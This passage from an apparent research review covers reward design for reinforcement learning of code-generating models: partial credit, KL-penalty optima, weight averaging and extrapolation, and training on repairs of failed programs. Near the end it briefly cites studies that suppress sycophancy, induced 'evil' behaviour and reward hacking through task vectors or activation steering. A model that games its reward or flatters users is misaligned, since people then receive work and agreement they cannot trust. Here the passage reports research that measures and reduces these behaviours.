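Each number in the last column is an average of six advantages, four from the first column of advantages and two from the second. For the fast programs, this is (4 × 0.375 + 2 × 0.75) / 6 = 0.5. The same holds for every group, because the team's version of GRPO subtracts the mean without dividing by σ. Ignoring the cap on update size, one step with the shaped reward is therefore the average of the six steps that the binary rewards would produce from the same attempts. This equality doesn't extend to whole training runs, because after the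 first step each model learns from its own attempts.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

To see where the shaped reward might lead in the long run, Zheng and colleagues analysed a simplified form of training. In this version, the model maximises its average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$:

$$\max_\pi \;\; \sum_y \pi(y)\,R(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

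The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The probabilities must add up to 1. Adding a multiplier λ for that condition and setting the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero gives

$$R(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} - \beta - \lambda = 0,$$

and solving for π(y) gives the optimum:

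$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}.$$

With a binary reward, this multiplies the probability of every successful program by $e^{1/\beta}$ and then rescales everything to add up to 1. Substituting the shaped reward gives

$$\pi^*_{\text{shape}}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y) \exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{6\beta}\sum_k R_k(y)\Big) \;\propto\; \Big(\prod_k \pi^*_k(y)\Big)^{1/6},$$

where $\pi^*_k$ is the optimum for the binary reward $R_k$. The shaped optimum is thus the geometric mean of the six binary optima, rescaled. It combines six models that the sweep could already aim for, and contains nothing new.

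For example, suppose 10% of the starting model's programs for the distinct-values problem are fast and correct, 30% are slow and 60% are wrong, and β = 0.5. The probability of a fast and correct program is then multiplied by $e^2$, or about 7.4, before rescaling.

| Program | Starting model | Optimum for $R_2$ to $R_5$ | Optimum for $R_6$ and $R_\infty$ | Optimum for the shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
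| Correct and fast | 10% | 20.8% | 45.1% | 29.8% |
| Right answers, too slow | 30% | 62.3% | 18.3% | 45.9% |
| Wrong answers | 60% | 16.9% | 36.6% | 24.2% |

Zheng and colleagues present this calculation as intuition, not as a proof that shaping must stay on the trade-off curve. They trained without a KL penalty, and the formula describes an end point rather than the path GRPO takes. Even in the simplified setting, the shaped model is not guaranteed to lie between the others, because a geometric mean of probabilities is not a weighted average of them.

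The formula and the experiment also differ on solve rates. In the example, the optimum for the strict reward has more than twice as many correct programs as the optimum for the relaxed one. In general, the optimum for a stricter reward has more correct programs, because a fully correct program gets the same boost under all six rewards and a stricter reward boosts fewer other programs. If training reached these optima, solve rates would rise with strictness, but in the sweep they stayed nearly flat.

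### Two shaped rewards on the same curve

The team trained the 32B model with the shaped reward in the pure-reasoning setting, and trained another copy with a continuous version. The continuous reward depends on the length $s$, in characters, of the smallest test input that the program fails:

$$R_{\text{cont}}(y) = \frac{\log_{10} s - 2}{4} \quad \text{for } 10^2 \le s < 10^6,$$

with 0 for a failure on a shorter input and 1 for passing every test. This version is kinder to the slow scan. The scan starts to exceed a 2-second limit at around 32,000 different numbers, or 320,000 characters. If the suite contains a test just above that size, the scan earns about 0.88, compared with 0.67 under the stepwise reward.

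Both models fell on the same trade-off curve as the models trained with binary rewards, with the continuous version slightly worse. Partial credit made the rewards smoother during training but did not raise the final solve rate. With one run of each version, a small improvement could easily go unnoticed, but a clear reduction in both slow and wrong programs would have been visible on the graph.

Zheng and colleagues think the exact formula matters little. Any such reward reduces the same test results to a single number, which doesn't show why a program failed.

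### A squared reward that beat the binary one

A third experiment gave the opposite result. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RefineRL*, trained small models to solve contest problems and to improve their own earlier solutions. The verifier runs the tests in a fixed order, counts how many of the |T| tests the program passes before its first failure, and squares the fraction:

$$R = \left(\frac{k^*}{|T|}\right)^2.$$

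A program that passes 8 of 16 tests before failing earns 0.25, and one that passes 14 earns about 0.77. A program that fails the first test earns nothing, even if it would have passed the other 15.

The team trained on about 4,500 problems from HardTests and about 4,200 refinement prompts. Each refinement prompt contained a problem, the model's earlier attempt, and either details of a failed test or a request to check the attempt again. They compared the binary reward, the plain fraction $k^*/|T|$ and the squared fraction on all of this data, and also trained a model with the squared reward but without the refinement prompts. The results are pass@1 for Qwen3-4B-2507, a later version of Qwen3-4B, on two sets of LiveCodeBench problems.

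| Reward | Refinement prompts | Version 5 | Version 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 62.7% | 55.2% |
| Binary | yes | 64.2% | 55.4% |
| Fraction | yes | 68.2% | 59.9% |
| Squared fraction | yes | 70.4% | 61.6% |
| Squared fraction | no | 67.0% | 58.0% |

With the data held fixed, the squared reward beat the binary one by 6.2 points on both sets. All three rewards used the same tests, so better tests cannot explain this gain. The refinement prompts added about 3.5 more points. Each score averages 16 evaluation runs, which does not account for variation between training runs. But in the threshold sweep, the standard deviation between seeds was at most 1 point for the 7B models, so a gain of 6 points is unlikely to be chance.

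The surprising part is how little the binary reward achieved. It raised the score by 1.6 points on one set and 0.2 on the other. When the team let each model revise its solution up to 16 times, the model trained with the binary reward scored 70.6% on version 5, slightly below the 71.3% of the untrained one. Partial credit had a weak competitor here, and several features of the setup could explain why:

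- **Smaller groups.** Each group had 8 attempts, half as many as in the Nanjing experiment. If a model solves a problem once in 20 tries, 66% of groups of 8 contain no success, compared with 44% of groups of 16.
- **Refinement prompts.** Some of these contain a faulty program without saying what is wrong with it. Fu and colleagues note that models rarely manage to correct such programs, so a binary reward would often give every attempt the same 0. There is no binary run without these prompts to show how much they matter.
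- **Training length.** One pass through the data takes about 270 steps. In the Nanjing experiment, pass rates were also ahead early on, and the lead had gone by step 768. A comparison made at an early stage of training would favour partial credit.

All three rewards have the form $(k^*/|T|)^p$. The fraction has p = 1, the squared reward has p = 2, and as p grows, partial credit shrinks towards zero and the reward becomes binary. The squared reward did best here. Fu and colleagues argue that squaring discourages models from collecting easy credit on the first few tests, which fits the finding that programs with high pass rates often take the wrong approach. The best exponent probably depends on how often the model succeeds completely, since that determines how much it can learn from a binary reward.

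This result mainly concerns wrong answers. Of the 2,721 failed attempts that the team used in refinement prompts for this model, only 280 had exceeded the time limit. The test suites also lean towards small inputs. For each problem, the team kept every test whose input and output were at most 512 tokens long, of which there were at least eight, and added at most eight others. The reward comparison reports only solve rates, so a shift between slow and wrong programs could have gone unnoticed.

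### Small credit as protection against faulty tests

Partial credit can also soften the effect of faulty tests, as it probably did in X-Coder's training. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, use partial credit for this purpose alongside a new set of tests called RobustTests. Their reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} 1.1 & \text{if the program passes every test,} \\ -0.1 & \text{if it passes none,} \\ 0.1 \times \text{the fraction passed} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

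A program that passes 199 of 200 tests gets just under 0.1, less than a tenth of the full reward. This small reward can still protect a correct program that misses the full reward, because the team trains with GRPO, which normally divides by σ, the standard deviation of the group's rewards. When no program in the group earns the full reward, this division makes even tiny differences count.

Suppose a faulty test rejects all four correct programs in a group of 16, and the other twelve programs pass half the tests. The correct programs get a reward of 0.0995 and the others get 0.05. Subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation gives the correct programs an advantage of +1.73, the same as they would get from a perfect verifier with a binary reward. But if one of the twelve has the same error as the faulty test and passes every test, its reward is 1.1. This raises the group's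 average to 0.128 and makes the correct programs' advantages negative. So partial credit protects the correct programs only if no program in the group passes the whole suite.

The new tests target faulty programs. A language model writes solutions, and the team keeps those that pass some but not all of the existing tests. The team then gives these programs to the model, which writes inputs that should break them. After checking the inputs with a validator, as in CodeContests+, the team groups tests that catch the same faulty programs and selects some from each group, which leaves about 200 varied tests per problem.

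To measure the effect, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on about 3,300 medium-difficulty problems from CodeContests+. The first four rows below show results from training without partial credit.

| Training | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces problems |
|---|---|---|
| Original CodeContests+ tests | 65.41% | 35.56% |
| Selection for variety, no newly written tests | 66.91% | 36.41% |
| Newly written tests, no selection for variety | 66.82% | 36.23% |
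| Both | 67.84% | 38.47% |
| Both, with partial credit | 68.39% | 38.50% |

The total gain on LiveCodeBench was 2.98 points, of which 2.43 came from the tests and 0.55 from partial credit. The 0.55 may be due to chance, since it is about the size of the variation between seeds that Zheng and colleagues measured for their own 32B model. On the Codeforces problems, partial credit added 0.03 points. Selecting for variety without writing any new tests already added 1.5 points, nearly three times as much as partial credit did.

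## Changing the balance by averaging weights or training on repairs

Changing the coverage threshold or the partial-credit formula requires another training run, and the resulting models still fall on the same trade-off curve. Zheng and colleagues found that they could move along the curve with much less compute by averaging the weights of two models they had already trained. By extrapolating past either model, they also reached parts of the curve that none of their training runs had reached. They then tried to move the curve itself by training models on their own failed programs.

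### Mixing a relaxed model with a strict one

In the tool-use setting, the relaxed model had trained under $R_2$ and the strict model under $R_\infty$. Every weight in the mixture is

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{relaxed}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{strict}}.$$

Suppose one of the 32 billion weights is 0.20 in the relaxed model and 0.26 in the strict one.

| α | Calculation | Weight in the mixture |
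|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.5 × 0.20 − 0.5 × 0.26 | 0.17 |
| 0 | relaxed model | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.26 | 0.23 |
| 1 | strict model | 0.26 |
| 1.5 | −0.5 × 0.20 + 1.5 × 0.26 | 0.29 |

At α = 0.5, the mixture is halfway between the two models (interpolation). At α = 1.5, it is past the strict model by half the distance between the two models (extrapolation). The same α applies to every weight. The arithmetic takes almost no compute, whereas each tool-use training run took about 4,600 GPU-hours.

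The method builds on two earlier ideas. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) subtracted a model's original weights from its weights after further training. The difference, known as a task vector, can be added to a model to strengthen a behaviour or subtracted to weaken it. In *Rewarded soups*, Ramé, Couairon and colleagues (2023) interpolated between models trained on different rewards, which let them choose the compromise between the rewards after training. Zheng and colleagues also interpolate between models trained on different rewards, but their two rewards check the same kind of success, one more strictly than the other.

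The two training runs were designed to differ only in their coverage threshold. Subtracting one model's weights from the other's cancels whatever both runs learned in the same way, so the difference should mostly reflect the strictness of the tests. But it also includes random variation between the runs, which extrapolation enlarges too. Mixing two models that differ only in their random seed would show how much this variation matters.

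### Where the mixtures fall on the curve

As α rises from 0 to 1 in the tool-use setting, resource-limit failures fall, correctness failures rise and the solve rate on hard problems stays nearly flat. The mixtures fall on the same curve as the separately trained models, so two training runs are enough to produce the curve that originally took six. Both failure trends continue outside this range, with fewer resource-limit failures and more correctness failures than the strict model when α is above 1, and the opposite relative to the relaxed model when α is below 0.

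The solve rate is stable from about α = −0.5 to α = 1.5. Outside that range it drops, because format errors rise sharply as more attempts run out of tokens. Agentic coding gives the cleanest curve, while results for the pure-reasoning mixtures scatter more and deteriorate earlier. The stable range is narrower for the 7B model, especially at the relaxed end, where format errors dominate below α = −1.

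A rough calculation suggests why the failures keep shifting in the same direction. For small changes in the weights, the logarithm of a program's probability changes approximately linearly, so apart from a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1,

$$\log \pi_\alpha(y) \approx (1-\alpha)\log \pi_{\text{relaxed}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{strict}}(y).$$

In the simplified training with a KL penalty, where the optimum is $\pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$ after rescaling, this mixture is the optimum for the combined reward

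$$(1-\alpha)R_{\text{relaxed}}(y) + \alpha R_{\text{strict}}(y).$$

This reward is 1 for a correct and fast program, 1 − α for a correct but slow program, and 0 for a program that fails the small tests. The table uses β = 0.5 and the same invented starting model as before, whose programs are 10% correct and fast, 30% correct but slow, and 60% wrong.

| α | Reward for a slow program | Correct and fast | Right answers, too slow | Wrong answers |
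|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.5 | 10.0% | 81.8% | 8.1% |
| 0 | 1 | 20.8% | 62.3% | 16.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 34.3% | 37.9% | 27.8% |
| 1 | 0 | 45.1% | 18.3% | 36.6% |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 51.0% | 7.6% | 41.4% |

At α = 1.5, a slow program gets a lower reward than a wrong one, which did not happen under any reward in the threshold sweep. At α = −0.5, a slow program gets a higher reward than one that is both correct and fast.

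The calculation correctly predicts the direction in which the failures shift but, as with the shaped reward, it doesn't predict the flat solve rate. The linear approximation also becomes less accurate as the weights move further from the trained models, so it's unsurprising that extreme mixtures break down.

Extrapolating along a single training run is a different task, and its predictions can be checked against the run's actual weights. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) describes fitting a straight line to the first 75 steps of a run and using it to predict the later weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model. By step 500, the cosine similarity between the predicted and actual changes had fallen from 0.72 to 0.35 (1 means the same direction), and the predicted change was 2.7 times too large. A mixture at α = 1.5 has no actual training run to compare with, so the extrapolation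 can be judged only by the programs it generates.

### Do the accepted programs run faster?

Resource-limit failures can become less common just because more programs give a wrong answer before they time out. Zheng and colleagues therefore compared running times for the strict model and the mixture at α = 2 on 141 problems that both solved. The mixture's programs were 1.14 times as fast, taking about 12% less time. On problems where the strict model's program needed more than a second, they were 1.30 times as fast.

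This is evidence that extrapolation affects accepted programs as well as failures, but the effect is small. Replacing a quadratic algorithm with sorting can make a program thousands of times faster on a large input, so an average of 1.14 suggests that most of the programs used similar algorithms.

The 1.30 figure is probably too high, because the problems were selected by the strict model's running time. Suppose two equally good models each write a program for each problem, and each program is equally likely to take 0.5 or 1.5 seconds. If we look only at problems where the first model's program took 1.5 seconds, the second model's programs average 1 second and appear 1.5 times as fast.

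Counting only shared successes also leaves out every problem that the mixture got wrong. If one model solved 100 problems slowly, and another solved 60 of them quickly and got the other 40 wrong, the second would look better on this test. The test can also understate the mixture's speed gains, because it excludes problems on which the strict model timed out and the mixture passed, where extra speed helped most.

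A measure that covers every task avoids both omissions. *RLPF* reports such a measure alongside the share of correct programs. A model trained only on correctness scored 50.0% for correctness but 31.7% when speed also counted. A combined score would be particularly useful for the mixture at α = 2, because it lies outside the range where the solve rate is stable.

### Different mixtures solve different problems

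The nearly flat solve rate hides a lot of movement. Across all the mixtures, the 123 hard problems divide as follows:

| Solved at | Share | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Every α | 24.4% | 30 |
| Some α | 47.2% | 58 |
| No α | 28.5% | 35 |

The changes are gradual. To compare two mixtures, the team divided the number of problems that both solved by the number that at least one solved. This overlap is above 80% for neighbouring values of α and falls to about 55% between α = −2 and α = 3.

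Some of this movement is due to chance. A model that solves a problem in one attempt out of fifty will often miss it in one evaluation and solve it in the next. Neighbouring mixtures are almost the same model, so their overlap roughly shows how much chance contributes. The further drop to 55% is too large to dismiss as chance, although part of it comes from the extreme mixtures running out of tokens on problems they could otherwise solve.

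As α rises, the failures also shift from exceeded limits to wrong answers, even on problems that no mixture solved.

### Pooling the mixtures

If different mixtures solve different problems, a group of them should solve more than any one alone. The best single model solved 66 of the 123 hard problems. Adding interpolated mixtures raised the total to 79, and adding extrapolated ones raised it to 88, the total for the whole line. But these totals count a problem as solved if any mixture ever solved it, and each added mixture means more attempts.

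A fairer comparison generates the same total number of programs per problem whether it uses one model or both. Suppose only the relaxed model can solve one problem and only the strict model can solve another, each with a 2% chance per attempt. With 250 attempts per problem, the strict model almost certainly solves its own problem and never solves the other, for an average of 0.99 problems solved. Splitting those attempts evenly between the models gives each problem a 92% chance of being solved, for an average of 1.84. With only ten attempts per problem, the averages are 0.18 for the strict model alone and 0.19 for both, so pooling helps noticeably only when there are many attempts.

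Zheng and colleagues let each method generate 250 programs per hard problem. A pool of five mixtures, including extrapolated ones, raised pass@250 by 3.3 points over the best single model, which means it solved four more problems (95% confidence interval, one to eight). The pools with only interpolated mixtures gained less.

The team selected this pool on the same 123 problems, which probably inflates the gain. They also chose the best single model on these problems, but they had far fewer single models than pools to choose from. For example, 15 candidates can form 3,003 pools of five. The confidence interval reflects the choice of problems but not this search through pools.

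In the more convincing test, the team selected pools on LiveCodeBench version 5 and evaluated them unchanged on the hard problems added in version 6, which date from February to May 2025. The pools beat the best single model only when both the number of sampled programs and the number of allowed submissions were large enough. The comparison favoured the single model, because the team chose it on version 6 itself. Some of the gain therefore transfers to newer problems, but pools selected directly on version 6 did better, so some of the original gain was specific to the version 5 problems.

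When only a few submissions are allowed, as in a contest, the pool can do worse than a single model because the extrapolated mixtures add many wrong programs. Filtering the candidates on the public examples first helps. With 250 candidates, this filtering and a single submission, the pool was about two points ahead on version 5, though the team had also used version 5 to select the pool. Public examples are usually small, so they can expose wrong answers but not slow programs. Filtering should therefore help mixtures beyond the strict model more than those beyond the relaxed one.

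The comparisons hold the number of programs equal, but not the computation. A mixture that often reaches its token limit uses more computation per attempt, so the advantage might be smaller if computation were equal.

The benefit of pooling programs from several mixtures doesn't depend on differences in test strictness. In another experiment, Zheng and colleagues mixed the weights of a 7B model trained in the standard way with those of one trained to succeed in at least one of eight attempts. Pooling 200 programs from each of five mixtures solved 5.4 percentage points more of the hard problems than 1,000 programs from either original model. Almost all of this gain came from interpolation. Including an extrapolated mixture added only about half a point, or one problem out of 203.

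### Which layers control the balance

Averaging changes all 64 layers of the 32B model, but the middle ones matter most. Zheng and colleagues built models that took some layers from the strict model and the rest from the relaxed one. All of them stayed on the trade-off curve and succeeded on between 32.8% and 37.4% of attempts at hard problems. Swapping the first or last 16 layers had little effect, while swapping the 32 in between reproduced the full change in failures. Eight of those, layers 24 to 31, accounted for about half of the change in timeouts. The differences between the two models' weights were spread almost evenly through the network, so the middle layers' effect was not due to much larger weight changes there. Other behaviours may depend on fewer layers. Noël, in *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon*, reports that editing one layer could reduce or increase a model's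 tendency to defer to users' mistaken opinions in ten of eleven models.

### Weight arithmetic on other unwanted behaviour

More recent work has used task vectors to suppress behaviour unrelated to code. In *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, using a language model to score how strongly each behaviour appeared. Subtracting an ordinary task vector lowered the score for sycophancy from 92 to 32 and the score for evil from 95 to 9, and reduced scores on tests of general knowledge and mathematics by at most about 1.5 points. The model normally scores 0 for evil, so the researchers presumably induced the behaviour before suppressing it. A vector computed from the model's activations, with no additional training, lowered the scores further, to 15 for sycophancy and 0.5 for evil.

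Subtraction can also damage abilities that should stay intact. In *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to remove ten skills from a robot control model, one at a time. Five edits removed the target skill and left the others reasonably intact, three target skills resisted removal, and in two cases every other skill collapsed as well. When they tested the five successful edits from new starting positions, the removed skills still never worked, but the remaining skills kept only 52% of their normal success rate on average, and only 4% after one of the edits.

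*Geometry of Values* (2026) reports a failure similar to the format errors in extreme mixtures. Its task vector came from training a model to prefer one value over another, which also taught the model to follow the output instructions, so reversing the whole vector damaged the model's formatting along with its preference. Zheng and colleagues take the difference between two models that have both learned the format, which should largely avoid this problem, at least for moderate values of α.

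*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) adjusts a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer, instead of its weights. The paper reports significantly less reward hacking without a comparable loss of ability, and vectors taken from coding tasks also worked in other domains. None of these four studies extrapolates between two models that differ only in the strictness of their rewards, so it remains unknown whether that version of the method works outside contest programming.

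### Training on failed attempts

Mixtures trade slow programs for wrong ones, or the reverse, but do not reduce both at once. Zheng and colleagues suspected that reducing both would require more information about why programs fail, which neither stricter tests nor shaped rewards provide.

A method called online fixing trains the model on repairs of its failed programs as well as on its ordinary attempts. Whenever an attempt fails during training, the model makes further attempts from a new prompt containing the original problem, the failed program, summary statistics from the tests and brief advice. The advice mentions edge cases and logic errors for wrong answers, and better algorithms and data structures for timeouts. The prompt does not reveal the hidden inputs or their expected outputs.

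Online fixing gives the model extra attempts at the problems it fails, and the extra attempts alone could help. The team therefore trained a control model that received the same number of extra attempts but saw only the original problem statement. Both methods used the same number of weight updates as standard training, though generating the extra attempts took more computation.

The table shows the 32B model's results in pure reasoning. The last column is the share of failed programs from the whole benchmark that the model repaired in one attempt.

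| Training | Hard, pass@1 | Hard, pass@5 | All, pass@1 | All, pass@5 | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 29.2% | 46.5% | 61.5% | 72.7% | 22.2% |
| Extra attempts only | 30.8% | 48.4% | 61.2% | 73.3% | 20.8% |
| Extra attempts with failure information | 30.9% | 45.8% | 62.6% | 72.8% | 28.1% |

On hard problems, online fixing raised pass@1 by 1.7 points, but a control trained without the failure information gained 1.6. The failure information therefore had no measurable effect on pass@1, and on pass@5 the model trained with it scored 2.6 points below the control.

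The failure information may have helped more on the whole benchmark, where online fixing finished 1.4 points ahead of the control. The two were level on hard problems, so this gain must come from easy and medium ones. The published margins of error are only 0.1 to 0.2 points, but they measure variation across the last three evaluations of each run, not between runs. The gap is well above the variation between 32B runs in the seed study, so it is probably real, but a single pair of runs isn't enough to be sure. The gap was wider earlier in training, so the failure information may have sped up learning more than it raised the final level.

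Repair improved most, from 20.8% with the control to 28.1% with the online-fixing model. This is unsurprising, since only that model had practised repairing programs. Each model tried to repair its own failures, so the three did not face exactly the same task.

In the tool-use setting, online fixing scored 36.2% on hard problems, compared with 34.7% for the control and 34.6% for standard training. On the whole benchmark, the scores were 65.2%, 64.3% and 64.5%, respectively. These differences are about as large as the margins of error, and Zheng and colleagues call the evidence exploratory.

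The types of failure offer some support for the original idea. In pure reasoning, both online fixing and the control had fewer resource-limit failures than standard training, but only online fixing also had fewer correctness failures. That would be an improvement in the trade-off between slow and wrong programs. Yet online fixing and the control solved almost the same share of hard problems, so if online fixing produced fewer wrong programs there, it must have produced more slow programs or format errors than the control.

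The control also removes the failed program, the test statistics and the advice together, so the gain on the whole benchmark, if it is real, could come from any of them. Training one model with only the failed program and another with only the test statistics would show whether it matters that a model learns why its program failed.
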